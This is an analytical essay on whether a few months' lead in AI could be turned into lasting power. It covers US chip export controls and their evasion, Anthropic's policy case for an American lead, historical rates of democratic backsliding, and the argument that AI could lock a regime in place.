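American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, provide the longest record of an attempt to slow a rival's AI. Amodei's account of DeepSeek's chips shows how chips get past such controls. The company reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Some were H100s, which it could only have obtained through smuggling. Others were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the government closed that loophole in October 2023. The rest were H20s, which were still legal when he wrote.

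The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power, but its best models have stayed close to America's. Four years after the controls began, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American model. Anthropic attributes this to talented Chinese researchers, distillation and evasion of the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips, not their use from abroad.

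The US took most of a year to close the loophole for overseas data centres. The House passed a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. A Commerce Department rule tightening control over overseas access to advanced computing took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Congress was also close to adopting stricter limits. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for them after a spy scandal. One bill would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).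 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One of the three would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Even a complete ban would work gradually, because China would keep the chips it has. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. If China's stock stopped growing, its share of the world total would fall to two-thirds of its present level in four months and to a sixth in 18 months. A ban adopted at the start of a four-month lead would have only a modest effect before the lead ended.

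A government can also reverse its policy. Amodei wanted the H20 banned. The American government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, then announced in July that it would grant them. By late 2026, according to Faisal, it was allowing sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case.

A leading company could also lobby for rules that burden its competitors, such as expensive tests or licences, perhaps out of sincere concern for safety. But major laws usually take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Sabotage can start within days, but an operation as successful as Stuxnet would gain the leader only about six months.

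### The case for a lasting American lead

Amodei's suggestion that a temporary lead could become durable depended on export controls. In January 2025 he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many chips.

He did not say how long the first lead would have to be. He thought that if China got the chips, it could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead even if its AI was no better than America's. A country that catches up in AI may therefore still be weaker than the leader, or may become more powerful.

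404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that Amodei was offering a choice between domination by an all-powerful American AI or a Chinese one. Amodei had written in a footnote that the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. But he also described a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies, so the objection is fair with regard to military power.

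Anthropic developed the argument in *2028*, its May 2026 policy paper. In the scenario it prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China does not match that year's major advances until 2029 or 2030. The lead's effects outside the laboratory then strengthen it too. More countries buy American AI and join the coalition that sets the rules for it, skilled researchers move to where the best models are, and the United States can bargain with China from a stronger position.

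In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap systems around the world. Anthropic thinks this could shift the balance of power in China's favour. If so, a lead of a few months helps little if a country adopts AI slowly. Jeffrey Ding drew a similar conclusion from the history of earlier technologies.

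Anthropic would profit from almost everything it recommends, including the chip controls. A law against distillation would protect its models, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. Its argument could still be right, but the company is an example of a leader asking a government to slow diffusion.

*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticises Anthropic for trying to slow China down instead of calling for cooperation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Ding's newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma and accuses it of refusing to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic does answer one objection, that a shortage of chips will push Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods. It replies that the country with more chips will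 find more of these methods.

The controls have been in place for four years and the lag is still measured in months, which is the harder problem for Anthropic. Loopholes may well be the reason. But if every failure counts as a reason to tighten the controls, it is hard to say what result would show that they cannot produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### If the leader is the one who slows diffusion

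The diffusion view holds that concentration becomes dangerous only if diffusion slows. This is much less reassuring if a leader can slow diffusion. A four-month lead might then matter even if nobody can do anything irreversible in four months, because the leader could use that time to lengthen the lead.

So far nobody has clearly used an AI lead to keep power after rivals caught up. The steps a company can take alone are quick, but they don't slow its rivals' own research. Chip controls can slow that research, but only a government can impose them, and they take a year or more to have much effect. Rivals can also see a ban coming and stockpile chips. A government that directs its country's leading laboratories is the main worry, because it could withhold their models at once and use the extra months to restrict chips.

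A leader that controlled something every rival needed could restrict access to it without waiting for a new law. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from ASML. A government that already had authority over those companies could cut off its rivals' supplies by decree, though the chips those rivals had already installed would keep running.

### How long rulers have taken to remove checks on their power

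A leader who cannot prolong an AI lead can still use it to change the country's institutions. The best-studied examples are elected leaders who weaken the courts, parliament and the press. Their changes usually remain until somebody reverses them.

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden rates every country's democracy from 0 to 1, using the judgements of several thousand experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, with most of the drop in 2025. A decline of that size took over four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, eight years in Serbia under Aleksandar Vučić, and about ten years in India under Narendra Modi and in Türkiye under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

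These scores are less reliable than a count of coups because they rest on opinion. V-Dem also reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the free and fair vote of 2024. The president's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, so American voters could still check the president.

Entrenching power can take years, as it did in Hungary. Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without any other party. Parliament adopted a new constitution a year later and a new electoral law in December 2011. At the next election, in 2014, the party kept its two thirds with about 45% of the vote. The main legal changes took about 20 months, and the first election to test them came more than two years later.

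Democracy broke down faster in Benin, where Patrice Talon won the presidency in 2016 in a relatively free and fair election. Nord and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2018 and the breakdown to 2019, when the authorities let no opposition party stand for parliament. The opposition returned to parliament in 2023 with 24% of the seats, but Benin was still an autocracy in 2025.

### Whether AI could turn those years into months

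AI could greatly speed up some of this work. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries as becoming less democratic. Media censorship is the most common tactic, used in 32 of them, and 30 repress civil society organisations. Both tactics require people to read, listen and keep files, which AI can do quickly and cheaply. AI could also draft laws, search for legal weaknesses and identify officials who might resist. If it could do a ministry's work, a president could dismiss the staff without halting the government.

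But in the cases above, the speed depended mainly on how many other people went along. Orbán needed his two-thirds majority. In the United States, V-Dem's rating of how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while its rating for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The president signed 225 executive orders that year, and Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. A better AI model might have produced more orders, but earlier presidents were not held back by a shortage of drafts.

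Elections and judges' terms also follow a calendar. If a country votes every four years and a four-month lead begins at a random moment, the chance that an election falls within it is only about 8%. A government that knows when its next model will be ready could time its plans better, or use the lead to influence an election whose result would last for years.

Moving faster also has a drawback for the ruler. Democratic decline is usually gradual and often hard to notice, so opponents may disagree for years about whether it is happening. A president who tried to do everything in four months would give them a clear reason to unite.

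AI could therefore plausibly help a leader who already had a loyal majority make legal changes in a few months that took 20 months in Hungary. It would help much less with winning that majority, or with getting courts and officials to accept the changes. The armed forces could also refuse to accept them, at least until machines did most of the forces' work.

### How reversible such power has been

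Power gained in this way has often outlasted its holder's time in office. Poland's Law and Justice party governed from 2015 until it lost the 2023 election. The new government has struggled to undo some of the party's changes, and in 2025 Poland was still less democratic than in 2015, according to Nord and colleagues.

Mauritius recovered faster. Its government censored the media, harassed journalists and was caught wiretapping its opponents, and by 2023 V-Dem no longer counted the country as a democracy. The government lost the 2024 election anyway, and Mauritius regained its democratic status in 2025. A government with AI could analyse far more conversations, but it would still have to use what it learned to win votes or make arrests.

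In an interview reported in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, the political scientist Carolina Plescia stresses that opponents should act early, because democratic decline is much harder to reverse once institutions are damaged. The end of an AI lead doesn't repair those institutions. If a ruler has used a four-month lead to take over the courts and the electoral commission, an opposition party that gets an equally good model in month five must still challenge him through courts and elections he controls.

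These cases also weaken the assumption in Anthropic's paper that an American lead is a lead for democracies. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, and dropped it from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in a year. Extending a country's lead to protect democracy abroad would also give whoever governs that country more time to use the lead at home.

### Whether AI could keep a regime in place indefinitely

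Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, made a much stronger claim with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AI able to do everything humans can do could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Their argument starts from the reasons institutions change. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. Members disagree about what the founders meant, or stop caring. An AI system doesn't have to die, and its owner can store an exact copy of it. Later systems could consult that copy when the founders' wishes were unclear, and the institution could check every new system against the copy before giving the new system any power. Loyal AI could also do the work of officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel.

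Exact storage of goals is the easiest part to believe. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and once a year restores damaged copies to match the majority. The majority would be corrupted about once in two billion years, while a single copy would last about a century on average. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a saboteur who alters them all or a flaw that was present from the start. It also assumes that the first AI has the goals its owner wanted, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

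Defeat from outside is a much bigger problem for a ruler whose lead has ended. If foreign rivals have a 1% chance of overthrowing him each year, his regime has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume an institution that no outsider can defeat, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create it. A four-month lead could produce such an institution only if it resulted in world domination or in an agreement that rivals kept after they had caught up.

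A regime can last for generations without dominating other countries. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, even though the country's economy and technology are far behind South Korea's. It has had nuclear weapons since 2006. A nuclear-armed ruler with an automated police force might be just as hard to remove, even if every foreign government had better AI.

AI as capable as the ruler's would help domestic opponents organise, find evidence of corruption and protect their messages. But the ruler would still control the police, and could seize the data centres that opponents would need to run it. A model on a home computer would be about a year behind the best if the pattern of 2025 continued.

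The spread of AI to rivals would do even less to make a ruler depend on human supporters again. Forethought notes that once AI has replaced his police and soldiers, he could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power. This does not require the best AI. Once models good enough to run a police state are cheap and widely available, every autocrat can use them, so the spread of AI may make existing dictatorships more durable.

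An automated regime would still need replacements for worn-out chips and robots. Few countries can make advanced chips, so foreign governments might weaken the regime by refusing to sell it chips, if they could agree on a ban and prevent smuggling. The ruler would also have to stay in power while he automated the regime, which would probably take years. If he lost his AI lead before he finished, he would still depend on soldiers and officials who could defect, and his opponents would have AI as good as his.
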